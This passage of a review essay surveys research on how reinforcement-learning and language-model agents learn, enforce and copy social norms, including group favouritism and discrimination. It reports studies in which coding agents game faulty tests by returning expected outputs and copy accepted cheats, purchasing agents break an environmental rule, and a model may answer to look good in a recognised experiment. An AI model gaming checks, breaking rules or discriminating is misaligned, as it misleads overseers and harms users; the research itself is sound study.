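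Sanctions are public. At every step, each agent receives a record of who could have fired at whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. The agents do not see one another's rewards.

Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that takes an image of the scene and estimates the probability, Ψ(o), that the group would punish. The agent then receives an extra reward, Ω, that depends on whether its own punishing agrees with the estimate:

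Ω(o, a) = +α if the agent fires and Ψ(o) ≥ 0.5

Ω(o, a) = −β if the agent fires and Ψ(o) < 0.5

Ω(o, a) = 0 if the agent does not fire

Here o is what the agent sees and a is what it does. In the main experiments β was twice α, so the agent lost more for punishing the wrong agent than it gained for punishing the right one. The agent learns to maximize the sum of Ω and the game's own points.

This norm-compliance reward applies only to enforcement. An agent earns nothing extra for complying, but it complies because being hit makes it lose time and points. It also loses nothing if it leaves a violation unpunished, so these groups do without the punishment of non-punishers that Boyd and Richerson's result relied on.

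The researchers stop training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. Once agents give up a behaviour, the records contain no new examples of it, and a classifier still in training might stop identifying it as something the group used to punish.

### How chance becomes a norm

In one of the two games, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster its berries grow, so the group harvests most if it plants a single colour. Any agent can replant a patch in another colour, but planting takes time that it could spend eating. Each berry is worth 1 point, except that eight agents get 2 points for red berries and the other eight get 2 points for green. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, so everyone can see who has been planting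 and which colour they planted.

Vinitsky and colleagues found a "bandwagon" effect, in which the agents magnify weak patterns in their early, largely random punishing. Part of the explanation is that punishment is rare, so the researchers trained the classifier with equal total weight on punished and unpunished encounters. With this weighting, the classifier should label a behaviour as disapproved once agents punish it more often than average, even if they seldom punish it.

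Suppose half the agents in view are grey and half are red, and early in training others happen to fire at 3% of the grey ones and 2% of the red ones. Grey agents then make up 60% of the punished encounters and just under 50% of the unpunished ones, so an accurate classifier gives grey a score of about 0.55. Firing at a grey agent now adds α to the shooter's reward, while firing at a red one subtracts β. The agents therefore fire at grey more often, and the gap is wider in the next records. If the early rates had happened to be reversed, the agents would have learned to punish red instead.

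The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, also rewards agreement. Its agents eat apples, which grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution, and splitting the effort equally is no better than not cleaning at all.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents without the extra reward. In both games, groups with the extra reward earned more points on average, even after subtracting the points that punished agents lost. In the berry game, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average. Agents with the extra reward fired the beam about as often as those without it in the berry game, and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from a change in how they used the beam.

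### The blue field

Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent prefers. The game's rules allow a rough estimate of what this cost them. A field of one colour grows about three times as many berries as a field split evenly among three colours. If agents eat whatever grows, and each would eat one berry in a given time on the evenly split field, their points in that time are as follows, ignoring the time they spend planting:

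| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| All green | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

A blue norm is therefore much better than no norm, but the group earns a third less than it could with red or green. Moving from blue to red would double the points of eight agents, and the other eight would earn no less once the field had changed.

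A single agent still has little reason to start planting red in a blue field, because a lone red patch hardly grows and the agent that planted it turns red and becomes a target for sanctions. In runs that reached a single colour, planting changed little later in training. The blue fields drifted slightly, which Vinitsky and colleagues think may be because no agent prefers blue.

To see which parts of the design mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time in the cleaning game. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's return rose early and then fell quickly. The researchers are unsure why, but the classifier may have forgotten violations that no longer happened, or learned to recommend punishing cooperative agents because others still punished some of them by mistake. When agents learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves, groups did better than those without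 the extra reward but worse than those with public records. Making α and β equal lowered the return slightly.

The classifier had to be frozen, which helped keep a useful norm in place but would also preserve a harmful one. If people later joined the group and started punishing different things, the agents' classifiers would still predict disapproval based on the old norm.

Vinitsky and colleagues warn that norms "may ossify inefficient economic systems or unfairly discriminate against classes of people". In some games, they write, their agent might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for a social scientist who wants to model real societies.

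### A taboo on a harmless berry

In the Classifier Norm Model, norms arise on their own. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) instead fixed the norms in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them.

The agents gathered 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent ate it, every further berry that agent ate was worth only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

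The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry was marked, meaning that the other agents saw it change colour. The third kept this taboo and added a silly rule, under which eating one particular harmless berry also marked an agent.

A punisher lost 20 points for firing at an unmarked agent and gained 15 for firing at a marked one. The target lost 35 points either way. Firing gained the punisher points on average only if more than four in seven targets were marked, so an agent that fired without looking carefully would lose points.

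Populations learned to avoid the poison only if they had taboos. With either set of taboos, they also ended up with more points in total than populations without any, even counting the points lost through punishment. Surprisingly, populations that also had the silly rule did better for a while than those with only the useful taboo. Training lasted about a billion steps, and this advantage was statistically significant between roughly 300 and 600 million. At its clearest, the gap was about 1.4 times the standard deviation among populations, a large effect. There was no significant difference in the last 400 million steps.

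Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to the order in which agents learn. Agents first have to get good at punishing, which means recognising a marked agent, chasing it and hitting it. Others can work out which berries to avoid only once punishment is quick and reliable. With two taboos, agents break more rules early on, so everyone gets more practice at punishing. This skill transfers between taboos because a marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate.

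The researchers checked this by placing single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents from populations with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those whose agents punished more readily early in training were much less inclined to eat the berry later (correlation −0.86). The correlation was weaker with the silly rule (−0.46) and not statistically significant, possibly because all of those populations punished a lot.

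An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, also found that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into firing at innocent agents, while those with the silly rule did not. The group lost 55 points for each such mistake and 20 for each correct punishment. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify because there were more kinds of berry or its effects took longer to appear, though the pattern was uneven.

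Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves and gave agents large rewards for enforcing them. Their experiment therefore shows that a pointless rule can speed up learning, but they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why human societies have so many pointless rules.

### Finding out whether anyone enforces the rules

Pointless rules may also help people who already know how to punish, by showing them whether a group enforces its rules at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce this argument with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke, although cold arrows also work. One man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers is mocked by the others and does not socialise with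 the rest of the village. Anyone who sees how they treat him learns that the group notices broken rules and responds to them.

This information is valuable to someone deciding whether to rely on the group. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, each interaction has a possible victim and a bystander. If the bystander is a punisher, nobody breaks the rule. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and nobody knows the true share. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander would have punished.

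Suppose a member thinks that 60% of the others punish, based on the equivalent of only two observations. Meeting one bystander who does not punish lowers the estimate to 40%, which may be enough to make the member leave a good group. Silly rules let members gather evidence more safely. If 99 out of 100 interactions fall under silly rules, a member can watch ten interactions and expect only 0.1 of them to involve an important rule.

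Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members under three conditions:

- Members suddenly lost confidence in a group that still had enough punishers. When nine in ten interactions fell under silly rules, and it cost members very little to show that they would punish, about 75% of groups survived, with around 50 members each on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.
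- The share of punishers really had fallen to 40%. Groups with many silly rules then broke up sooner, which was better for their members.
- Members already had a good idea of how many others punished. Silly rules then told them little and were mostly a cost, and groups with more of them were more likely to collapse.

### The same skill with a harmful rule

These two benefits do not depend on what the other rules require. In the berry experiment, an agent saw only that another was marked and earned 15 points for hitting it. The punishing agent would have earned the same if the mark had meant that the other had done something useful, such as leading others away from the poison. Practice at punishing agents for eating the harmless berry would have prepared the agents to punish that too. When a village reliably mocks a man for his feathers, everyone has reason to expect punishment if they defy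 a rule that exploits them.

Whether silly rules do more good than harm should therefore depend on a group's other norms. Silly rules help if most of those norms are useful, as Gintis assumed when he explained why people internalize norms. The simulations cannot show how often that is true, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined important rules as ones that protect victims, and any member could be the victim. Members of the simulated groups could also leave. The software agents at the research institute, which give visitors less computer time than staff, cannot leave, and neither can the visitors if they need the computers.

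The berry experiment is an even weaker guide to rules that target who someone is. When agents learned to avoid the forbidden berries, there were fewer violations to punish, and the burden of enforcement fell. If an agent were marked for its own colour, it could not learn to avoid the mark. If the mark returned after each punishment, others could keep punishing the same agent, gaining 15 points and taking 35 from it each time.

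### Norms against a class of agents

None of these experiments included a norm against a class of agents. The all-red field comes closest, since agents that prefer green earn half as much as the others there and risk punishment for planting the colour they like. But that norm applies equally to every agent, and Vinitsky and colleagues measured the group's total return, not how it was divided among the agents. Their classifier works from images, so it could presumably learn to single out agents by a permanent colour as easily as by one that reflects their work.

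Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) examined part of this problem in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, where agents chose partners for a boat race. Each boat needed two rowers, and a bad rower slowed the boat, which reduced its partner's score. Players were purple or teal, and in some training populations colour was linked to how well a player rowed. Each player also wore a unique badge, so agents could have judged one another individually, but every type of agent the researchers tested relied heavily on colour. Agents with a memory relied on it less, as did agents trained in less biased populations.

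Agents that rely on colour also earn less. In the researchers' theoretical model, good partners are worth 3 points a race and bad ones nothing, and half the partners of the preferred colour are good. Over eight races, an agent that always cooperates with partners of that colour earns 12 points on average. One that starts the same way but then watches everybody and chooses only good partners earns 22.5. The first strategy survives because it is easier to learn. No agent in the boat race punished another for choosing the "wrong" colour, so the agents discriminated without a norm requiring it.

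Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) studied how group bias spreads through a population in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated 100 simple learning agents that exchanged opinions on yes-or-no questions. Each agent came to trust those it agreed with and learned the opposite of what distrusted agents told it. Each also had a label, A or B, that had nothing to do with the questions. The researchers biased some agents to treat messages from their own label as agreeing with them more than they did, and messages from the other label as agreeing less.

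Even without bias, the population split into two hostile camps, but these were unrelated to the labels. When every agent had a moderate bias, the camps followed the labels, and A and B agents came to hold opposing opinions. When half the agents had a stronger bias, trust followed the labels but opinions did not. In smaller populations, this last pattern persisted after a million interactions in each direction between every pair.

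Caticha and colleagues conclude that testing agents one at a time could reveal the bias but not which state the population would reach. However, their agents did not develop the bias themselves, and they discriminated by withholding trust. No agent was penalized for trusting an agent with the wrong label, so the study cannot show whether unbiased agents would start to discriminate to avoid punishment.

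Norms that disadvantage a class may be stable without punishment. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses which norms can spread among agents that adopt whatever benefits them most. One example is two cars meeting at a crossing. Suppose going while the other car stops is worth 4, stopping while the other goes is worth 1, both stopping is worth 3 each, and a crash is worth 0. A traffic light can solve the problem, because each driver does best by obeying the light when the other does. Puelma Touzel assumes that the signals favour neither driver. Without that assumption, a rule that teal cars always stop for purple ones would also be stable. A teal driver who defied it would crash and get 0 instead of 1, and a purple driver who stopped would get 3 instead of 4.

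### Newer work on learned norms

Much recent research on learning agents aims to produce helpful norms. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn how to assign reputations to one another rather than using a rule fixed by a designer. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a wider shift from explaining how norms emerge to designing them, and mentions the maximin agents of Woodgate and colleagues as an example.

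In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newcomer can learn a community's hidden rule. They wrote 50 deliberately arbitrary rules for simulated places such as a café and a clothing shop. The other agents follow fixed programs, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks the rule. Each agent belongs to one of three groups, shown by shirt colour, and some rules make access to doors or seats depend on the group. These rules have the form of segregation, but the researchers did not set out to measure whether they disadvantage any group.

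Most of the newcomers in the study were language models, but two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent were also trained from scratch on each rule. These agents finished their task without breaking the rule in 8.0% and 12.7% of tests in a familiar layout, and in 2.0% of tests in a new one. For the family of rules that includes the group-based ones, the figures in the familiar layout were 0% and 9.1%. One of the two kinds completed every task when there were no penalties for breaking the rule or bumping into others, so the tasks themselves were easy enough.

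Reinforcement-learning agents of this kind may therefore be poor at learning a discriminatory norm simply because they are poor at learning complicated norms in general. But Li and colleagues gave each agent only a million steps of training, far fewer than the hundreds of millions in the DeepMind experiments. They also penalised newcomers for breaking rules but never rewarded them for punishing others, and the programmed agents could not change their behaviour in response to a newcomer, so a bandwagon like the one in the berry field could not have started.

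## Do language-model agents take up unfair behaviour from the group around them?

A language model can pick up a group's habits from a page or two of text, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents in the berry field needed millions of steps to learn what their group punished. In 2026 several teams tested whether language models copy unfair or dishonest behaviour from the agents around them. Most did, though a few conformed much less. The teams did not reward the models for conforming, so the results show a disposition the models already had.

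### Two groups with meaningless names

Chen ran the largest of these experiments, with about 4,400 simulated societies and eighteen models, fifteen from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names each time so that none could carry a meaning. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. By the end, an agent's log had about thirty entries recording who gave what to whom, and which group each belonged to. Chen then showed the agent its log and asked it to divide ten more points between one candidate from each group. Chen measured favouritism as the points the agent gave its own group's candidate minus the points it gave the other.

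In earlier experiments of this kind, agents had to give all the points away, so they lost nothing by being generous. Chen compared this with a version in which agents could keep points for themselves, and the apparent cause of favouritism changed from the group labels to the log. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to give all the points away, the labels alone produced 9.57 points of favouritism, and the log added only 0.43. When it could keep points, the labels produced 2.25 points and the log added 7.75. With the log, the model gave everything to its own side in both versions. But in the first version, the labels alone had already brought favouritism close to the maximum, so the log could have little visible effect.

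Chen suspects that asking a model to choose between two groups when it has nothing at stake invites it to act out its membership. The original prompt told agents that they would receive nothing whatever they chose. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of choices that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter, and it fell to zero when agents could keep points. An agent that allocates money or computer time usually gives something up, so the version in which agents could keep points is probably the better guide to their behaviour at work.

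A log of two rounds was enough to bring GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna close to their maximum favouritism, while some other models were still becoming more biased after ten or twenty. The log also made most models more generous. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without it, but at most 2.8 with it on all but two models.

Chen makes the strong claim only for the nine stronger models, because rewording the prompt could remove the log's effect on smaller ones. On GPT-4.1 mini, rewording cut the effect from 3.8 points to nothing.

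### Scripted histories

In live play, an agent's own choices help produce the log it later reads, so Chen also wrote logs to control what agents saw. In one script, each group favours its own members. In a second, everyone splits the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favours the other group. Chen also split up the first script, showing some agents only their own supposed choices and others only everyone else's. The table gives favouritism in points out of ten for four of the models when they could keep points.

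| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other side | Self-favouring script, own choices only | Self-favouring script, others' choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

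All eighteen models were fair after the even script, with favouritism below 1.6 points, and they favoured the other side after the script in which their own group did so. The models therefore had no fixed bias towards their own group in this task, but a log of unfair behaviour made nearly all of them unfair.

GPT-6 Astra also favoured its own group once the script showed other agents favouring theirs. In live play, it had split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Sonnet 5.5 had also split them evenly. But Astra had opened every game with an even split, so its live logs contained almost nothing else for it to copy. A company that tested Astra only among copies of itself would have found it fair, and might then have deployed it among unfair agents.

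Opus 5.5 went about a third as far as Terra when its group favoured the other side, but less than a tenth as far when its group favoured itself. A weaker overall tendency to conform should have reduced both scores by about the same proportion, so something seems to limit Opus's conformity only when its group favours itself. Repaying generosity cannot explain the gap either. Opus rewarded a generous outsider in another test, but in the self-favouring script it gave its own side almost nothing extra, even though they had been generous to it.

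Chen calls this a built-in reluctance, but the experiment recorded only what Opus chose, so it cannot show where the reluctance comes from. Opus may have learned in training that favouring one's own side is unfair. It may avoid choices that look self-serving, which would explain why it copied generosity towards the other side. It may also have recognised a well-known type of psychology experiment and given the answer that would look good. Sonnet comes from the same company and conformed in both directions, so the company's general approach to training cannot by itself explain the reluctance. Chen ran only some of the tests on the Claude models, with eight societies for each condition, and the reluctance might not appear in other tasks.

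### One member's record and the group's verdict

The scripted tests hid the group labels when the agents chose between two candidates, so the agents had to recognise the candidates from the log. When Chen also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the labels were visible, new names made almost no difference in 11 of the 15. The agents treated individuals they knew according to their past behaviour, and strangers according to their label. Treating strangers this way is discrimination in the ordinary sense, since the label was all the agents knew about them.

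A record of generosity can protect an outsider. In one script the groups favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent, and the one from the other group had always been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. When Chen made the labels visible again, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also went back to slightly favouring the insider. A visitor whom the agents know may therefore do well in a group that discriminates against visitors, but a new visitor has no such record.

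Showing agents how much wealth each member has may also reduce favouritism. In societies with three groups of unequal wealth, GPT-4.1 mini showed 6.7 points of favouritism when it could not see anyone's wealth and 4.0 points when the list of members included it.

Chen also tested how agents respond to mistreatment by their own group. Over five scripted rounds, two named members mistreated the agent while the rest of the group went along with it. Most models then stopped giving to their group and kept eight or nine of their ten points. Afterwards, one of four things happened: the two offenders apologised, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing was done. On 14 of 15 models, the reprimand did the most to restore the agent's attachment to the group. Fifteen rounds later, Terra's favouritism towards its own side was 2.3 if nothing had been done, 6.1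 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the offenders themselves almost nothing.

The success of this reprimand, a form of sanction, suggests that these agents respond to their group's public disapproval. But the reprimand was for mistreating an insider, and it restored the agent's bias against outsiders along with its trust. Chen did not test whether agents would become fairer if their group reprimanded them for mistreating outsiders.

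Whether agents punished a cheater also depended on the group's verdict. When a member of the group was caught cheating, agents could give up one of their points to disavow the cheater publicly, and nearly all agents did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share who did so fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. The Claude models varied widely even without an excuse: every Haiku 4.5 agent disavowed the cheater, compared with 12% of Sonnet agents and no Opus agents. So a lenient group can persuade some agents not to enforce a useful norm. The experiment did not test whether a biased group could persuade agents to punish a member who treats outsiders fairly.

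### Conforming to be accepted and conforming to be right

People go along with a group for at least two reasons. They may want the group to accept them (normative conformity), or they may think the others know something (informational conformity). Either reason could apply to Chen's agents. An agent that reads a log full of favouritism might show favouritism itself to fit in, or because it concludes that the game is meant to be played that way.

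Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the two motives for conforming by using a question with no right answer. They told a model that it was at a meeting of twenty people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The model privately preferred one fruit, and the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see how the model voted. The colleagues' opinions were equally informative in both versions, so any extra conformity in the open vote had to come from the model's vote being visible to others.

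Four of the six models conformed more in the open vote. Five conformed more when the prompt said the vote would count in their performance review than when it said it would not. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the open vote but reacted strongly to the performance review. Five models also conformed more when told that their colleagues had seen the room and noted the colour of its walls, which gave them reason to think the colleagues were better informed. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

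Bito and colleagues then examined how each kind of pressure changed the internal activity of a larger Llama model. Up to about the 25th layer, the two changes pointed in different directions, which suggests that the model processes the two pressures differently. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the prompts also differed in subject matter, since one described the ballot and the other described the room.

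Another of their tests is closer to how discrimination can start. Each model read about earlier meetings in which colleagues had backed a speaker in a green shirt. Then a different person in a green shirt gave an opinion. Three of the six models followed this person more often than they followed someone in a yellow shirt, even though shirt colour had nothing to do with the fruit. One model did the opposite, and two followed neither.

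The models in this experiment are now old and the stakes were trivial, so newer models may not show exactly the same pattern. Still, the results suggest that secrecy would reduce conformity in some agents. Secrecy would probably not have made Chen's agents fair, because they conformed in one-off decisions where no other agent could reward or punish them.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

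Favouritism in a points game harms nobody outside it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking, which would matter more to a user, means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told the agent not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task it could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating one wrote code that returned whatever the test expected.

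Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. Seeing one accepted cheat was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

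Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence.

To test how much the group's apparent approval mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well when the record had no labels, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated when the record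 had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Vaid planted one persistent cheat in each network, and each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

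Agents did not keep cheating in every setting. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, and on a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Much of the influence was apparently limited to the conversation in which the agent had seen the cheat, as it was with Chen's logs.

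Models again differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance to bad examples may not extend to all of Anthropic's models. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

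### Is copied cheating a norm?

A common behaviour is a norm only if members expect it of one another and back it with approval or disapproval. Vaid argues, with some justification, that the automatic check supplied the approval. The check rewarded cheats by labelling them as accepted and penalised honest code by labelling it as rejected, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining why they had copied a cheat.

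But the approval came from a test program, not the team. No teammate objected to honest work, and some agents objected to cheating. Much of the copying did not require a group. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Vaid offers a simpler explanation for part of the result. Every correct solution failed the test, and the record showed agents code that passed. This would explain why many agents copied cheats that the record had marked as rejected.

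In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but these cost nearly twice as much as the others. Any model could see how to break the rule, so it could learn from another buyer's example only what was tolerated or what it could get away with. News that another buyer had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models. News that another company had been fined had a much larger effect, and raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% when the fine was small and audits were unlikely. A peer's misconduct did much less damage here than in Vaid's teams, which is some evidence that peers influenced Vaid's agents mainly by showing them how to break the rules.

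Copied cheating is therefore at most a weak kind of norm. The agents had some sense of what was allowed and a useful trick to copy, but there is little sign that they felt they owed it to others to cheat. Correcting the faulty test would remove the reason for this kind of cheating, but it would not change a norm that members enforced on one another for its own sake.

### What agents expect of one another

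Chen describes group favouritism as conformity to an observed norm, but agents that favour their group after watching others do so may only be imitating them. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, object to this kind of inference in general. Agents may converge on the same behaviour because they share expectations, because it benefits them, or because they copy one another, and an observer cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

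Twelve agents played twenty rounds of a game in which groups of four pay into a common fund. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The two answers correspond roughly to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. If a norm is forming, the agents' answers should become more alike and should help predict what the agents do next.

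The agents' views of what was acceptable drew closer together, although they agreed less about this than about what was typical. For each unit by which an agent's contribution fell short of what it considered acceptable, it tended to contribute about 0.21 more in the next round, compared with 0.17 more for each unit below what it considered typical. GPT-4o mini's opinion of what was acceptable, however, did not predict its next contribution. Contribution data alone would not have revealed this difference between models.

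The researchers also replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers who thought that half the usual contribution was acceptable. The newcomers conformed more when the group had been playing for longer. In groups that had played for twenty rounds, the gap between the newcomers and the rest almost closed within five rounds, but in groups that had played for ten, it closed only partly. The established behaviour in this game was cooperation, but nothing in the result suggests that newcomers would conform less to harmful behaviour.

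The method has weaknesses. The agents' answers went into their prompts for the next round, so an agent may have been following its own earlier answers rather than a belief about the group. Asking the questions was enough to raise contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of ten. The researchers also asked what was acceptable, whereas a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense is a belief about what others think one ought to do. All four models in the main tests were small.

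Researchers could still learn a lot about favouritism by asking similar questions. An experimenter could tell Chen's agents that their group had favoured one another out of habit and would not mind an even split. An agent that had conformed because it thought the group expected favouritism should then stop, while one that was only copying the group should continue.

### Copying what nobody enforces

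*Reading the Room* provides direct evidence that some models imitate more than they should. In its experiments, a newcomer joins a debate in which the other agents share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Some of these agents also have quirks that nobody requires, such as inserting a made-up word. Models that were better at following the rule also copied more of the quirks. This happened even with a system designed to compare accepted messages with rejected ones.

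The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave other agents quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying used up words needed for the task. Newcomers kept copying the quirks until they had too little room for the rule or the answer. A newcomer that understood which behaviour mattered would have skipped the sonnet. With the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

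Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at telling a group's rules apart from irrelevant behaviour. They took eight rules that the model had followed perfectly in their simulated cafés and shops, and made all the other agents perform an irrelevant action as well. The model never mistook this action for the rule, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules. The task was easier in one respect, because a red cross appeared over anyone who broke the rule, whereas the debaters in *Reading the Room* only refused to answer.

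The models tested by Li and colleagues had the opposite weakness. They learned mainly from penalties for their own mistakes, less from the penalties others received, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a segregation rule that did not exist, under which agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept to this rule even though it saw others break it 173 times without penalty, and dropped it only after it was itself penalised for something else.

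These two weaknesses would make agents vulnerable to discriminatory norms in different ways. An imitator might start to discriminate just because those around it do, even if they would never punish it for being fair. An agent that learns from its own penalties would start only after being punished for being fair, which would happen quickly in a group that enforces the norm.

Imitation can also entrench behaviour without sanctions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that populations of agents could stay stuck on an opinion because each agent kept following the majority, even when they would have reached the opposite opinion had they started evenly split.

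### Telling a model to value conformity

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose actions that a community's hidden rule allowed. On similar rules that were not in its training data, the model completed its task without a violation in 2.0% of tests, compared with none before training. A version also trained to judge other agents' actions did so in 13.7% of tests. The rules were arbitrary, so the experiment does not show whether such training would make a model adopt an unfair norm.

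A simpler way to make a model value conformity is to tell it to. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) asked three open models for advice on a game in which two players can each pay to produce a benefit for both. In the Snowdrift version, a player earns $2.25 if both cooperate, $3 if only the partner does, $1.50 if only the player does, and nothing if neither does. The prompt also gave the percentage of the community who believed that cooperating was good.

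With only this information, the models tended to cooperate less as X rose. They seem to have reasoned that a partner from a cooperative community would do the work, so they could safely refuse. When the prompt added that the user cared about money, consistency and conforming to the community, cooperation generally rose with X instead.

The researchers' formula for conformity shows why it should. If φ is the weight on matching the community, then

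conformity reward for cooperating = φ · X/100

conformity reward for refusing = φ · (1 − X/100)

Suppose 90% of the community believe in cooperating and the partner is certain to cooperate. Refusing earns $0.75 more, but cooperating adds 0.8φ more in conformity reward. Ignoring consistency, a player should cooperate once φ exceeds about 0.94.

This experiment suggests that these models can identify a norm without giving it any weight, and that a single paragraph in the prompt can make them give it weight. It also suggests that the copying in Chen's and Vaid's experiments is not inevitable, because the models here used information about their community against it until they were instructed not to. But a model trained on a conformity reward, rather than given an instruction, might conform even in settings where nobody had mentioned conformity, and these experiments cannot show how strongly.

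Klingborg and colleagues also tried the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which refusing to cooperate always gives the higher payoff. The models could satisfy the community by endorsing cooperation without giving up that payoff. When the prompt asked them to state publicly what others should do as well as to act, they increasingly endorsed cooperation as more of the community believed in it, but they hardly ever cooperated. They cooperated with any consistency only when the prompt asked for conformity and didn't let them state a belief. An agent with a conformity reward might likewise learn to praise its group's norm without following it, which would be reassuring if the norm were harmful but worrying otherwise.

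## Can an agent tell an unjust norm from a merely arbitrary one?

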